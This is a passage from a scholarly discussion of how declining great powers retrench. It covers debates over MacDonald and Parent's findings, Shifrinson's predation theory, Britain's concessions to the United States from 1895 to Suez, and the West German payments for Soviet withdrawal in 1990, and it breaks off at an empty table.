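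None of the four conditions predicts much by itself. But every great power with three or four of them in its favour retrenched, compared with 44 to 67 percent of those with two or fewer. If these percentages refer to the book's sixteen cases, that is seven out of seven and four to six out of nine.

The most uncertain of these conditions is whether anyone suitable will take over. In 2011, when Parent and MacDonald urged the United States to cut back, World Politics Review objected that the retreat might not be orderly and that friendly powers might not fill the gap. The political scientist Kyle Haynes later built a theory on this point. In his account, declining states begin to withdraw earlier where a compatible successor is willing to uphold the regional order, and withdraw faster from regions that matter less to their security. In *Retrenchment and Regional Tradeoffs*, Parent had qualms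 about the details but called the theory "real progress".

### Objections to the measure

Haynes had been one of the first critics of the original article. He and William R. Thompson responded to it in an exchange of letters, *Decline and Retrenchment* (2012). One dispute was over using GDP to identify decline. MacDonald and Parent replied that GDP is objective, that no rival index works across so many countries and periods, and that their critics accepted the main argument anyway.

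The historian Philip Zelikow, who served in five American administrations, took up the same objection in *Decline or Renewal?* (2019), his review of the book. He points out that neither the United States nor China ever appears in the data as a declining power. China is absent even though tens of millions of people starved there during the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962. The United States is absent because its economy stayed first in the ranking, despite the long fall in its share of world output after 1960. Zelikow would rather list the periods when a country's leaders seriously debated its decline. Leaders act on what they believe about their position, so a statistic they never saw can't explain their choices.

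His list might triple the number of cases, but he expects it to support MacDonald and Parent's main claim. His own examples are mixed, however, because China under Mao responded to weakness in opposite ways. During the Great Leap Forward, it completed its break with the Soviet Union and attacked India. After the Cultural Revolution, which also weakened the country, it retrenched and sought better relations with the United States.

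The choice of GDP ranks also affects the finding that matters most here, the rarity of war. A state that starts a preventive war while it is still ahead, and wins, never loses its rank and so never enters the data. Zelikow notes that the book leaves out Germany's fear of decline before 1914 for this kind of reason. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was telling his aide how quickly Russian power was growing, but Germany had not lost rank, as the measure requires. Zelikow doesn't think Bethmann was planning a preventive war. Still, the case shows that the low rate of war in the data describes states that had already fallen, and is weaker evidence about states that saw the fall coming.

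The five-year window causes further problems. A change of rank comes at the end of a long process, and a government may have cut its commitments, or refused to, well before it. Five years is also a short time to judge a strategy. The window for Britain's second case closes in 1913, just before the First World War. Russia's five years after 1903 include a lost war against Japan and a revolution, so it is hard to separate a chosen retreat from exhaustion. MacDonald and Parent regard the short window as a strength, because retrenchment shows up even within it. The Cato Institute, which favours a smaller American military role, quotes them on this point.

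Ma argues that MacDonald and Parent's book does much more to explain which form of retrenchment a state chooses than why it retrenches instead of fighting. Two of the sixteen cases, Britain from 1946 and the Soviet Union from 1987, were highly belligerent during their decline, although neither launched a preventive war. Ma also observes that only three of the sixteen cases come from after 1945, and that all six of the detailed studies come from before it. MacDonald and Parent expect nuclear deterrence to make retreat easier, since a state that can't be invaded has less to fear from giving up distant positions. Ma replies that the same security could make leaders more willing to take risks.

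### Is first place different?

Defense One's *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline* (2018) argues that a state gives up far more by losing first place than by slipping from third to fifth. Germany may not care much about its rank among the large economies, but a leading state may fight to keep control of the rules. The same review observes that Britain is the declining power in six of the sixteen cases and Germany the rising power in eight. The pattern could therefore reflect those two countries' habits, especially Britain's skill at making concessions, more than a general rule. The review also doubts that regime type matters so little. An autocracy has no free press or elections to expose a failing policy, and may persist with it for longer.

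MacDonald and Parent concede part of this. They expect a top-ranked state to be slow to retrench, because its large reserves of power let it ignore the warning signs for longer. Of the six cases they studied in detail, only Britain from 1872 began at the top, and it retrenched less then than it did after 1908, when it ranked lower and had more potential allies. This fits their theory, but one case is very little evidence.

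They see the same pattern in recent US behaviour. The number of American troops in the Middle East fell from more than 250,000 at the height of the war on terrorism to about a tenth of that, though they expected any further withdrawal to be gradual. They think rank is the only one of the four circumstances that works against retreat there. But the Middle East is a favourable case, because a state will find it far easier to leave a less important region so that it can compete with its main rival than to make way for that rival.

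### How rising states treat a weakening one

Whether a declining power can retreat safely depends on how the rising state responds. Joshua Shifrinson, an American political scientist, examines that response in *Rising Titans, Falling Giants* (2018). He calls his explanation predation theory and sets out its two parts in *Partnership or Predation* (2020).

A rising state will generally support a declining one that could help it against another great power that threatens the riser. Otherwise, it will try to take advantage of the decliner's weakness. How far it goes depends on the decliner's armed forces. The stronger they are, the less help the decliner needs as a partner, and the more harm it can do to a riser that tries to exploit it.

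Together, these give four strategies.

| | Decliner has strong forces | Decliner has weak forces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful against another threat | Bolstering: limited, occasional help | Strengthening: sustained, costly help |
| Not useful | Weakening: slow, cautious erosion of its position | Relegation: an all-out effort, short of war, to end its great-power status |

The best illustration is American policy towards Britain after 1945. The United States wanted Britain as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and at first gave it modest support. American help grew sharply in early 1947, when the British economy came close to collapse and British forces in Europe and the Mediterranean shrank. Britain received $3.2 billion of the $13 billion in Marshall Plan aid, about a quarter. Shifrinson argues that the Soviet Union also supported Britain at first, hoping to use it against the United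 States, and turned against Britain in late 1947 once the British had clearly joined the American side. His other main case is American policy towards the declining Soviet Union, which he regards as predatory.

### Disputes over the theory

Reviewers admired the archival work in Shifrinson's book but doubted how it classified some states' behavior. In *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*, the introduction to a roundtable on the book, Larson rejects its claim that Stalin propped up Britain. In 1945 and 1946 the Soviet Union demanded a share of Italy's former colonies and a base on the Turkish Straits, both of which would have undermined Britain's position in the Mediterranean. Shifrinson treats Soviet restraint in Greece as support for Britain, but Larson thinks Stalin was keeping his side of a bargain in the hope that Britain would leave him alone in Poland. The same act can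 fit either reading, so the theory is hard to test.

Stacie Goddard of Wellesley College questioned whether the theory rests on material power as much as Shifrinson intends, because a decliner's usefulness depends partly on whether it is politically willing to help. Britain became less valuable to Moscow for a domestic political reason, which was that anti-Soviet politicians were in charge in London. She was also puzzled that Shifrinson classed American policy towards nineteenth-century Britain as relegation, since Britain had largely accepted American dominance of the western hemisphere and the United States had no particular reason to undercut Britain elsewhere.

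William Wohlforth of Dartmouth College pointed out the theory's uncomfortable implication that a rational rising state should crush a rival that can neither help it nor resist, even one that is cooperating. Jeffrey Taliaferro of Tufts University answered that this can backfire. Relegation ended the Soviet Union's status as a great power but could not keep Russia down indefinitely, and Russian resentment of how the Cold War ended has lasted for decades. Larson adds that treating a declining state with respect costs much less than propping it up, and makes revenge less likely.

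MacDonald and Parent found that six of fifteen retrenching states regained their old rank, which gives a rising state another reason for caution, since a weak neighbour may well become strong again. Russia recovered quickly after its defeat and revolution in 1905, patched up its rivalry with Britain and by 1912 had astonished Europe with its growth. Zelikow thinks this success was more dangerous than the decline had been, because it made Russian leaders assertive and German leaders afraid. A state that retrenches and recovers may become the rising power that another state fears.

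### When retreat is safe

MacDonald and Parent's evidence suggests that declining powers seldom invite attack by cutting back. Shifrinson's suggests that a rising state can press its advantage in many ways without attacking, such as taking over the declining power's allies, shutting it out of negotiations or refusing it loans. Both findings can be true, and if they are, what a declining power cuts matters more than how much it saves.

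The bargaining model from the previous section shows why. Suppose the riser's chance of winning a war is 0.4, and the decliner gives up a naval base whose loss raises it to 0.5. In the earlier worked example, the decliner's payoff from fighting would drop from 5.4 to 4.5, which would lower the minimum it could insist on in any later bargain. If it instead withdrew a garrison that would play no part in a war between the two, its payoff would stay at 5.4 and it would also save money. Retreat is safer when it saves money without giving the rival a military advantage, and most dangerous when the most expensive positions are also the ones that hold the rival back.

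Nuclear weapons only partly remove this danger, because an arsenal that deters an invasion does not necessarily protect a state's influence over its neighbours. The Soviet Union had a secure second strike in 1990, and the United States still pressed its advantage once Soviet troops began to leave Eastern Europe. Taliaferro infers that conventional forces still matter between nuclear powers.

The decliner's other protection, its usefulness to the riser, depends on the riser fearing a third power more. Britain was valuable to the United States after 1945 because of the Soviet Union. When two states are far ahead of all the others, the declining one cannot be useful in this way, and its safety depends mainly on the forces it keeps. Shifrinson expects China to pursue a weakening strategy towards the United States, and Goddard agrees that a direct confrontation would make little sense while American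 forces in Asia remain so strong. But she asks whether slow weakening might prepare the way for relegation later.

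## How Britain gave way to the United States: shared values or shared enemies

Britain gave way to the United States gradually, from a dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895 to a humiliating withdrawal from Egypt in 1956. British governments could have refused the early demands, though doing so would have harmed Britain. By the end they had very little choice. An explanation that fits the early concessions may therefore fail for the later ones, and scholars disagree in large part because they study different periods.

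### Concessions in the Americas, 1895–1906

In July 1895 the American secretary of state, Richard Olney, sent London a note demanding that Britain submit to arbitration its dispute with Venezuela over the border of the colony of British Guiana. The note declared the United States "practically sovereign on this continent" and invoked the Monroe Doctrine, President James Monroe's 1823 declaration against further European colonisation in the Americas. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, refused four months later. In December President Grover Cleveland asked Congress to pay for an American commission to draw the border, and said the United States must resist any British encroachment beyond it. Both houses agreed unanimously.

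The American defence scholar Kori Schake argues in *Safe Passage* (2018), a talk on her book of the same name, that the United States would certainly have lost a war with Britain. Salisbury wanted to wait for tempers to cool, but his cabinet overruled him in January 1896 and Britain accepted arbitration. It thereby conceded the principle that Washington could step into a British quarrel with a third country because the quarrel was in the Americas. But the Americans agreed that fifty years of settlement would count as title, and in 1899 the tribunal gave Britain about nine-tenths of the disputed territory, though not the mouth of the Orinoco river.

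Britain's next concession was larger. Under the Clayton-Bulwer Treaty of 1850, neither country could fortify a Central American canal or control one alone. The United States now wanted its own canal, so that its fleet could move quickly between the Atlantic and the Pacific. In February 1900 the secretary of state, John Hay, and the British ambassador, Lord Pauncefote, signed a treaty that let the United States build and run a canal but not fortify it. The Senate demanded changes, which Britain rejected. In November 1901 Britain signed a second Hay-Pauncefote Treaty that left out the ban on fortification, giving up its veto and getting nothing comparable in return.

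The United States did keep its promise of equal Panama Canal tolls for the ships of all nations. When Congress exempted American coastal shipping in 1912, Britain protested, and President Woodrow Wilson persuaded Congress to repeal the exemption in 1914. This is a small example of a rising state keeping a promise it had grown strong enough to break, which a declining state can't count on in Powell's model.

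The third dispute concerned the border between Canada and Alaska's southern coastal strip. It had mattered little until the Klondike gold rush of the late 1890s, when Canada wanted a port at the head of one of the inlets. President Theodore Roosevelt sent troops to the area. In January 1903 the two governments agreed to put the question to six "impartial jurists", three from each side. Roosevelt's choices included his own secretary of war and a senator who had already made up his mind. Britain named two Canadians and Lord Alverstone, the lord chief justice of England, who voted with the Americans that October. The award, decided by four votes to two, cut Canada off from the sea along the strip and left it two of the four disputed islands. The two Canadians refused to sign. Britain itself lost nothing, because the territory it conceded to win American goodwill was claimed by Canada.

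By then Britain was also pulling its forces out of the region. Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, wrote in 1901 that he would never quarrel with the United States if he could avoid it, because the Americans could afford a navy as large as Britain's and then a larger one. Between 1904 and 1906 Britain closed or scaled back its naval yards at Halifax, Jamaica and Esquimalt, on Canada's Pacific coast, and withdrew its last regular garrisons from Canada. It kept Canada, its Caribbean colonies and the dockyard at Bermuda, but holding them now depended largely on American restraint.

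### Parity, a loan and Suez

The First World War made Britain dependent on American money. According to Schake, the British government studied whether President Wilson could force it to give up the war, and concluded that he could. In 1916 Congress also approved a shipbuilding programme that would eventually have given the United States a larger fleet than Britain's.

At the Washington conference, which ended in February 1922, the naval powers agreed to limit their total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Britain also let its 1902 alliance with Japan lapse in favour of a loose agreement among four powers to consult one another. It kept equality with the United States and superiority over everyone else, and it could still build as many cruisers as it liked, which it wanted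 for protecting trade.

Schake's *A Tale of Two Hegemons* (2017) describes this as a defeat. By her account, the Royal Navy then equalled all other navies combined, and British negotiators argued in vain that an empire spread over three oceans needed more ships than the United States did. The Americans threatened an arms race that would bankrupt Britain. In her talk, Schake added that every participant except Britain had won some special allowance. That overstates the case, because Britain won the right to build two new battleships, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, though the Washington treaty limited their size.

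Schake also notes that the American public was tiring of the 1916 naval programme, and that President Warren Harding traded it away for that reason. So the threat of an arms race was partly a bluff. But the United States scrapped ships to get the treaty, and accepted naval equality with Britain when its economy could have paid for a larger fleet.

The terms were harsher after the Second World War. The United States ended Lend-Lease, its programme of supplying allies without immediate payment, within days of Japan's surrender in August 1945. Britain had sold many of its foreign assets and could not pay for its imports. The economist John Maynard Keynes went to Washington hoping for a gift or an interest-free loan, and came back in December with a $3.75 billion loan at 2 percent interest, repayable over fifty years. In return, Britain promised to make sterling convertible within a year of the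 loan taking effect, so that foreigners who earned pounds through trade could exchange them for dollars. Convertibility threatened the sterling area, a group of mostly imperial countries that held their reserves in London and jointly limited their dollar spending.

Congress approved the loan in July 1946. Sterling became convertible on 15 July 1947, its holders rushed to buy dollars, and Britain suspended convertibility on 20 August with most of the loan gone. In a review of Schake's *Safe Passage*, the historian A. W. Purdue (2018) describes a Britain forced to give up its imperial trading bloc and then most of its empire. Britain gave up the trading bloc slowly, though. The sterling area and many of the preferential tariffs survived for decades, and the United States put up with both once it needed Britain against the Soviet Union.

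In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to attack Egypt in October, and used the fighting as a pretext to land their own troops on 5 and 6 November. President Eisenhower was furious, and his administration blocked Britain's access to the International Monetary Fund while speculators sold the pound. British reserves fell by $279 million in November. Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November, promised on 3 December to leave, and had its troops out by 22 December. The Fund then granted it $1.3 billion. Britain gave up the ability to fight a sizeable war against American wishes but kept the alliance, and in 1958 the United States agreed to share nuclear weapons designs with it.

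### Rival explanations

Schake argues that Britain gave way because the two countries had come to resemble each other. In the early nineteenth century, British governments saw the United States as a reckless democracy, and Americans defined their nation against Britain. Over the following decades, Britain widened the vote, while the United States abolished slavery, conquered the West and acquired overseas possessions. As she writes in a line quoted by Purdue, "America became an empire and Britain a democracy". When Britain faced three rising powers at once, Japan, Germany and the United States, it judged the United States the safest. As evidence from the Venezuela crisis, Schake cites an open letter in which some 350 members of Parliament urged the two countries to settle all their disputes by arbitration.

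Schake calls the peaceful transition highly contingent. It depended on, among other things, the timing of domestic reforms, the alliances forming in Europe and the shortage of other democracies, so her claim is much weaker than the claim that democracies never fight. The two countries' sense of being uniquely alike had faded by about 1920. Once the United States led, it spread its domestic principles abroad and undermined the British empire, which eventually disappointed Britain.

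In *How Enemies Become Friends*, the political scientist Charles Kupchan (2010) argues that strategic need starts reconciliation between rivals, while shared identity develops later and makes it last. In the first phase, a state with too many enemies offers one of them a concession, which must be costly, clear and hard to reverse, or the other side will suspect a trick. The stronger party usually moves first because it can better survive a rebuff. In the second phase, the two sides make a habit of mutual restraint. In the third, trade, travel and contact between their societies build trust. In the last, leaders and writers produce a new account of the relationship in which the two peoples belong together.

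In *Why Peace Breaks Out* (1989), Stephen Rock compared four relationships among Britain, the United States, Germany and France between 1895 and 1914 and concluded that power alone does not decide whether states are at peace. According to Kupchan's summary, Rock expects reconciliation when two states differ in what they produce and where they are strong, but resemble each other in politics and ideology. A manufacturer and a producer of raw materials gain from trade, whereas two manufacturers compete for customers. Similarly, a land power and a sea power interfere with each other less than two land powers do.

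Realists think Britain gave way almost entirely for strategic reasons. In *Kant or Cant*, Christopher Layne (1994) used the Venezuela crisis to attack the theory that democracies don't fight each other. He reasoned that if shared democratic norms had kept the peace, the two governments should have avoided threats and settled out of mutual respect. Instead, they came close to war, and Britain backed down because it was overstretched and had more dangerous rivals elsewhere. John Mearsheimer and others add that an ocean separated the United States from Britain, so a state that dominated the Americas did not threaten the British Isles, whereas one that dominated Europe would have.

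In *The Peaceful Transition of Power from the UK to the US* (2006), the Chinese scholar Feng Yongping takes a constructivist view, which treats states' interests as partly the product of how they see themselves and each other. Britain faced rising American and German power at the same time but came to identify only with the United States. On this view, a rising state's conduct matters because it helps shape how the leading state sees it. The political scientist Michelle Murray (2019) similarly argues that rising powers struggle above all for status. The Venezuela settlement fits her account well because Britain recognised American standing in the hemisphere, as Olney had demanded, and gave up hardly any land.

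*The Invisible Hand of Peace* also offers an economic explanation, attributing the friendship to private property and competitive markets. But those institutions were already old by the 1890s, and Congress raised tariffs to one of their highest levels ever in 1897, just as relations were improving.

### Kin who kept nearly fighting

Shared language, law and ancestry can't explain the change in how Britain dealt with the United States, because they were much the same in 1896 as in 1812. The two countries went to war in 1812, and British troops later burned Washington. They came close to fighting over Oregon in 1845 and 1846. In 1861, during the American Civil War, a Union warship stopped the British steamer *Trent* and seized two Confederate envoys, and Britain sent about 11,000 soldiers to Canada before the Lincoln government released the envoys.

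Shared political ideas are little better as an explanation. Flashnick (2014) found that the two countries held very similar views on peace, free trade and neutral rights, yet repeatedly came close to war. Their last serious material dispute arguably ended in 1871, when they sent American claims over British-built Confederate warships to arbitration, but relations took another quarter of a century to turn friendly.

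Haglund (2026), in *The 'Bismarckian Paradox' Explained*, attributes the delay to American republicanism. Americans needed a monarchy to define themselves against, and Britain's was the most readily available. Historians often blame Irish immigrants for American hostility to Britain, but Haglund finds that it was, surprisingly, strongest among the English-descended majority. Tuffnell, in *Uncle Sam is to be sacrificed*, shows that politicians of many kinds found anti-British language useful throughout the supposed reconciliation. In 1897 the Senate voted 43 to 26 for a general arbitration treaty with Britain, short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

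A chapter in *Accommodating Rising Powers* calls the dream of "Anglo-America" far more British than American. This weakens any theory that requires mutual affection, including the later phases of Kupchan's theory. It matters less for explaining why Britain accepted decline, since the British had to give things up. American dislike of Britain might have produced new demands, but Britain would not start a war over them as long as its own public and leaders thought well enough of the United States.

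Britain's best chance to check American growth had come much earlier, in the Civil War, when it could have recognised the Confederacy and helped it to win. Schake suggests that Lord Palmerston's government held back partly because Irish and Scottish emigrants had settled in the industrial North, and Palmerston feared that Lincoln could use their ties to home to stir up trouble in Britain. The links between the two societies thus restrained Britain through fear. Salisbury, the prime minister who had given way over Venezuela and the canal, wrote in 1902 that intervening in the Civil War could have cut American power down to "manageable proportions", and that a nation does not get two such chances. He had concluded that it was too late to resist, and had plainly not been won over by a sense of sameness.

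### Which enemies, and when

If Britain gave way because it had more dangerous rivals elsewhere, its concessions should have come as its fears of those rivals grew, and broadly they did. On 3 January 1896 Kaiser Wilhelm II sent a telegram congratulating the president of the Transvaal on defeating a British-backed raid, and eight days later the British cabinet decided to settle with the Americans. Germany passed a naval law in 1898 and another in 1900 that planned for 38 battleships. The canal treaty, the Alaska award and the withdrawal of British ships and garrisons all followed within six years.

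Germany can't be the whole explanation, though. In 1896 it had no significant battle fleet, and the Admiralty measured the Royal Navy against the fleets of France and Russia, which had been allies since 1894. In 1901 Britain's heaviest burden was the Boer War, which hundreds of thousands of British and imperial troops were fighting in South Africa. German shipbuilding explains the redeployments after 1904 much better than it explains the Venezuela settlement, because Britain was at first short of resources in general and only later faced a single main enemy.

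A shortage of means also doesn't determine which rival a government appeases. Britain sought agreements with several. Between 1898 and 1901 it held intermittent talks about an alliance with Germany. It allied with Japan in 1902, then settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia, the most autocratic of the great powers, in 1907. So Britain could make large bargains without shared values. But both sides made concessions in the agreements with France and Russia, while Britain made most of the concessions in the Americas.

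Geography accounts for much of that difference. The Royal Navy could shell New York, but it could not stop an American army from taking Canada, which had about 5 million people in 1900 against 76 million in the United States. A war would also have disrupted the trade that brought Britain much of its wheat and cotton. And American ambitions lay mostly in a region where Britain had few vital interests. Almost any prudent government would have made concessions there.

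Kupchan's opening phase passes this test because it also rests on strategic need. His second phase is harder to find. The United States responded to British restraint over Venezuela by rejecting an arbitration treaty, demanding canal fortifications and appointing partisans to the Alaska panel. Its repeal of the toll exemption in 1914 came closer to real reciprocity, but Britain had already withdrawn by then. Seva Gunitsky of the University of Toronto raised a wider objection in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 4* (Taliaferro, Anderson and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of Kupchan's book. Kupchan includes reconciliations that failed, but not rivalries in which a concession met with contempt or an attack, so his cases can't show how often the opening move works.

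Goddard, in the same set of reviews, thinks identity plays almost no role in Kupchan's own chapter on the British-American case. Britain saw that it could not hold the Western Hemisphere and ceded it to the United States, and talk of an "Anglo-Saxon" bond may only have helped win support for the decision. She contrasts this with the British-Japanese alliance, which Kupchan says failed because of race. Britain may have dropped Japan in 1922 simply because the Americans disliked the alliance. If so, Britain was again choosing the stronger partner, and racial feeling need not have been the reason.

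### What kinship did at home

Leaders used the language of kinship flexibly. In November 1899 Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, wanted an alliance with Germany, so he proposed an understanding between the "Teutonic race" and the two branches of the Anglo-Saxon race. The British press was hostile and the idea came to nothing. Germans were supposedly cousins too, but the government's options were limited because it could not make friendship with them popular.

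The difference showed again in December 1902, when Britain and Germany jointly blockaded Venezuela to collect debts. British newspapers and politicians attacked the government for acting with Germany and risking a quarrel with the United States, and by February 1903 the government had agreed to lift the blockade and accept arbitration. A few months later, another press campaign made the cabinet drop a plan to invest in Germany's railway to Baghdad, although the foreign secretary favoured it. The Alaska award that year was far more one-sided, but it caused no comparable revolt in Britain, and the anger was in Canada, whose residents could not vote in British elections.

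This is the best evidence that shared values had an effect of their own. Britain had strategic reasons to settle with both Germany and the United States, but public feeling made it politically easy to settle with the United States and very hard to settle with Germany. The British disliked Germany partly because they feared it, so sceptics can argue that public feeling was just another product of the threat. But in 1903 the German fleet was still much smaller than the British one, and the American economy was already larger than Germany's, so measured power alone does not explain why newspaper readers feared Germany more.

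Shared values could also make a declining state less afraid of what comes after the transition. Schake argues that a leading state will let itself be replaced only if it sees the newcomer's strength as adding to its own. The one-period bargaining example from the section on preventive war shows roughly how strong that view would have to be. There the decliner got 5.40 from war and at best 4.33 from peace, while the riser got 3.60 and 5.67. Suppose the decliner values each unit that goes to the riser at a fraction s of a unit for itself, because it expects to like the rules the riser will make. Peace is then worth 4.33 + 5.67s to it, and war 5.40 + 3.60s. The decliner prefers peace if s is above about 0.52, which means it must value the riser's gains more than about half as much as its own.

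If the same shift takes two periods, the threshold drops to about a third, and if it takes three or more, the declining power needs no such feeling. The shift from Britain to the United States took about four decades, so Britain could keep the peace for selfish reasons. Kinship made the concessions easier and probably quicker, and it may have helped Britain choose the United States over Germany. A faster transition would have required much stronger kinship.

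Some of the kinship also came after the fact. Schake says that after the Venezuela crisis there was never any question of a conflict between the two countries. But in 1927, after talks on limiting cruisers broke down, Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, told colleagues that it was right to keep calling war with the United States unthinkable, though everyone knew this was untrue. In 1930 the American army and navy approved War Plan Red, a plan for war with Britain that included invading Canada. Armed forces plan for unlikely wars, so this doesn't prove hostility, but Kupchan himself lists the absence of war plans as a sign of stable peace. Rock's theory better explains the tension between the wars. By 1920 both countries were industrial exporters with great navies, and his reasoning implies that such similar states should get in each other's way.

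### How willing the later steps were

It is debatable whether the Washington treaty was imposed on Britain. When Schake described it that way in 2018, an audience member objected that Britain had wanted some such outcome because it already thought the old order could not last. Schake agreed that Britain thought this but not that it had wanted such an outcome, citing British officials who worried after the First World War that the American navy might become a worse threat than the German one had been. The objection has some support, because the British government had already announced in 1920 that it would aim for a fleet equal to the next largest. Britain disliked the terms, but the treaty gave it a position it could not have kept in an open naval race, so a government acting purely on strategy would probably have signed too.

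Britain had no alternative to the loan, so the United States could set the conditions. The House of Commons accepted the loan in December 1945 by 345 votes to 98, with most Conservatives abstaining. Shared values did not secure the gift Keynes had wanted. In Congress, the loan's supporters did better by presenting Britain as a bulwark against the Soviet Union than by appealing to friendship, as Shifrinson's predation theory would predict.

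Eisenhower coerced Britain at Suez in 1956 without a military threat, because control over dollars was enough. The crisis clearly shows how little a peaceful outcome depended on British consent, since no British government could have fought the United States then, whatever its people felt about Americans. An article in Providence, an American magazine, considers ending the transition at Suez rather than at the Second World War, where Schake ends it, but concludes that Britain had by then been living in an American-made order for years.

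The aftermath of Suez is better evidence about the role of values than the crisis itself, because France suffered the same humiliation and drew the opposite lesson. It focused on the European Economic Community, built its own nuclear arsenal and left NATO's integrated command in 1966. Britain sought to repair relations with the United States within months. Its new prime minister, Harold Macmillan, met Eisenhower in Bermuda in March 1957, and the nuclear agreement followed the next year. A shared language may have helped, but so did wartime friendships, joint intelligence work and the prospect of American weapons technology, which France was not offered on the same terms.

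## Side payments and assurances: the Soviet withdrawal from Europe

A side payment is money, security, technology or standing that a state receives for accepting a settlement it would otherwise resist. The nuclear weapons designs that the United States shared with Britain after Suez were partly a side payment. In a much bigger case in 1990, West Germany paid the Soviet Union to take its army home and let a united Germany belong to NATO, the American-led alliance.

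### What a payment has to achieve

In the one-period example from the section on preventive war, the decliner attacked because it could get 5.40 by fighting and at best 4.33 from peace. The two states could divide only the disputed prize. Suppose the riser also has savings or a rich ally. If it pays the decliner 1.07 immediately, the decliner does as well from peace as from war. Before any payment, the riser gets 5.67 from peace and 3.60 from war, so it would pay up to 2.07. Any payment between 1.07 and 2.07 keeps the peace.

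A promise to pay next period is much less effective than paying now. To be worth 1.07 today, the later payment would have to be 1.19, and by then the riser will be stronger and have little reason to hand it over. A decliner that sees only an even chance of the promise being kept will want 2.38, more than the 2.30 the riser would be willing to pay then. If the decliner's confidence is below about 52%, no promise that the riser would want to keep can prevent the war.

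Other kinds of payment also differ in how easily the payer can take them back. An apartment block stays once it is built. Cutting the size of an army, like scrapping warships under the Washington treaty, takes years to reverse. A seat at a summit lasts only as long as the hosts allow. A spoken assurance is very easy to give and easy to abandon.

Someone other than the main rival can make the side payments. The United States gained a great deal from the Soviet retreat, but West Germany provided nearly all the money.

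### Conceding to one challenger to deter the next

*Rational Appeasement* (Treisman 2004) studies payments that run the other way, from a state defending its position to its challengers. Critics usually object that such concessions ruin a state's reputation and encourage others to make demands. Treisman answers that fighting uses up the resources a state needs to deter others.

His model has a central power that faces two challengers in turn. Each challenger can pay a tribute of, say, 2, or refuse and risk a fight in which each side loses 1. A strong centre wins the tribute if it fights, and a weak one wins nothing. The challengers don't know whether the centre is strong, but think there is a 75% chance that it is. After one fight, even a strong centre can collect only half as much from the second challenger.

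If the centre fights the first challenger, the second expects to lose 0.75 × (1 + 1) = 1.5 by refusing, which is less than the tribute, so it refuses too. If the centre concedes to the first, a strong centre keeps its full strength, so the second expects to lose 0.75 × (2 + 1) = 2.25 by refusing, and it pays. A strong centre therefore ends up with 2 by conceding and 1 by fighting. Since even a strong centre would concede, nobody takes the concession as a sign of weakness.

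In general, let t be the tribute, k the cost of fighting, p the chance that the centre is strong, and α the factor by which a first fight shrinks the winnings from a second. Conceding to the first challenger can deter the second only if t is at least k and no more than the smaller of 2αk and kp/(1 − p). In the example, t must be between 1 and 3.

Treisman thinks Britain slowed the breakup of its empire by conceding selectively, while Habsburg Spain under Philip IV hastened its decline by fighting to protect its reputation. He compares his result with two explanations that apply even with a single challenger. Powell showed that a declining state may concede to learn whether the other side's aims are limited, and Jack Hirshleifer showed that concessions can work on an opponent that loses interest in aggression as it grows richer. None of these arguments supports conceding to a challenger that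 would use its first gain to destroy the state.

### Letting Eastern Europe go

In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 and that every nation had the right to choose its own system. Within about a year, Communist rule had collapsed across most of Eastern Europe. Soviet troops had crushed unrest in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. The Soviet Union still had more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany alone, but this time they stayed in their barracks.

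Gorbachev did not plan much of the withdrawal. According to *German Unification from the Soviet (Russian) Perspective*, he and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, ignored it when Hungary opened its border with Austria, which destabilised East Germany. They were preoccupied with the independence movements in the Baltic republics and misjudged what would follow the fall of the Berlin Wall in November 1989. At the Malta summit with President George H. W. Bush a few weeks later, Gorbachev did not take up German reunification. Bush offered help with trade and pointed out that he had not gloated over the Wall's fall. Moscow was thus giving up its hold on the Eastern European governments before it had asked for anything in return.

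The retreat resembles the first step in Treisman's model. Intervening in Poland or East Germany would have taken lives and used up money and Western goodwill that Gorbachev wanted to save for reform at home. But the second step failed when Lithuania declared independence in March 1990. In the model, a concession deters the next challenger only if it still thinks the centre will probably fight. If its estimate of that chance falls from 75% to 50%, it expects to lose 1.5 by refusing, and it refuses. After watching Moscow let its allies go without a fight, the Lithuanians had good reason to lower their estimate.

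### The price of German unity

Germany was different because Moscow still had bargaining power there. The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France had held legal rights over Germany since 1945, and all four had to sign a settlement with the two German states. The negotiations over it were known as Two Plus Four.

Kohl, the West German chancellor, told Bush in February 1990 that Soviet consent might depend on cash. On 4 May the Soviets asked Bonn to guarantee a credit of 20 billion Deutschmarks (DM), then about $12 billion. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the diplomat who passed on the details, hated the request because he thought the money would be gone within months and that begging would invite harsher political demands. Kohl's adviser Horst Teltschik flew secretly to Moscow with two bankers, and Bonn agreed to guarantee a loan of DM 5 billion. Kohl then wrote to Gorbachev that he expected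 help in settling the remaining questions about unification. When the loan was ready in July, the Soviet government drew all of it within a week.

Others gave much less. Bush refused large credits, citing Lithuania, Soviet subsidies to Cuba and the slow pace of economic reform. The G7 group of leading industrial democracies turned down Gorbachev's request for aid at their July summit, according to the American transcript published by the National Security Archive (2016), a research institute in Washington.

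Historians disagree about when Gorbachev accepted a united Germany in NATO. Some date it to the Washington summit around the start of June, when he seemed to agree that Germans could choose their own alliance. A record of Bush's call to Kohl on the summit's second day, published by the National Security Archive (2020), undercuts this claim. An earlier National Security Archive collection (2010) points instead to East Germany's elections in March and Gorbachev's meeting with Kohl in mid-July. Gorbachev consented at the July meeting, where the two leaders barely discussed figures.

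On 5 September 1990, a week before the treaty was due to be signed, the Soviet ambassador asked for about DM 36 billion. The West German government had been considering DM 6 billion. On 7 September Kohl offered DM 8 billion by telephone. Gorbachev said he felt he had fallen into a trap and was unsure what instructions to give Shevardnadze for the final talks. Three days later they settled on DM 12 billion and an interest-free loan of DM 3 billion. The final sums are in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Abkommen vom 9. Oktober 1990* (1990), the bill to approve the agreement.

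| Item | Soviet request, 5 September (DM billion) | Agreement, 9 October (DM billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
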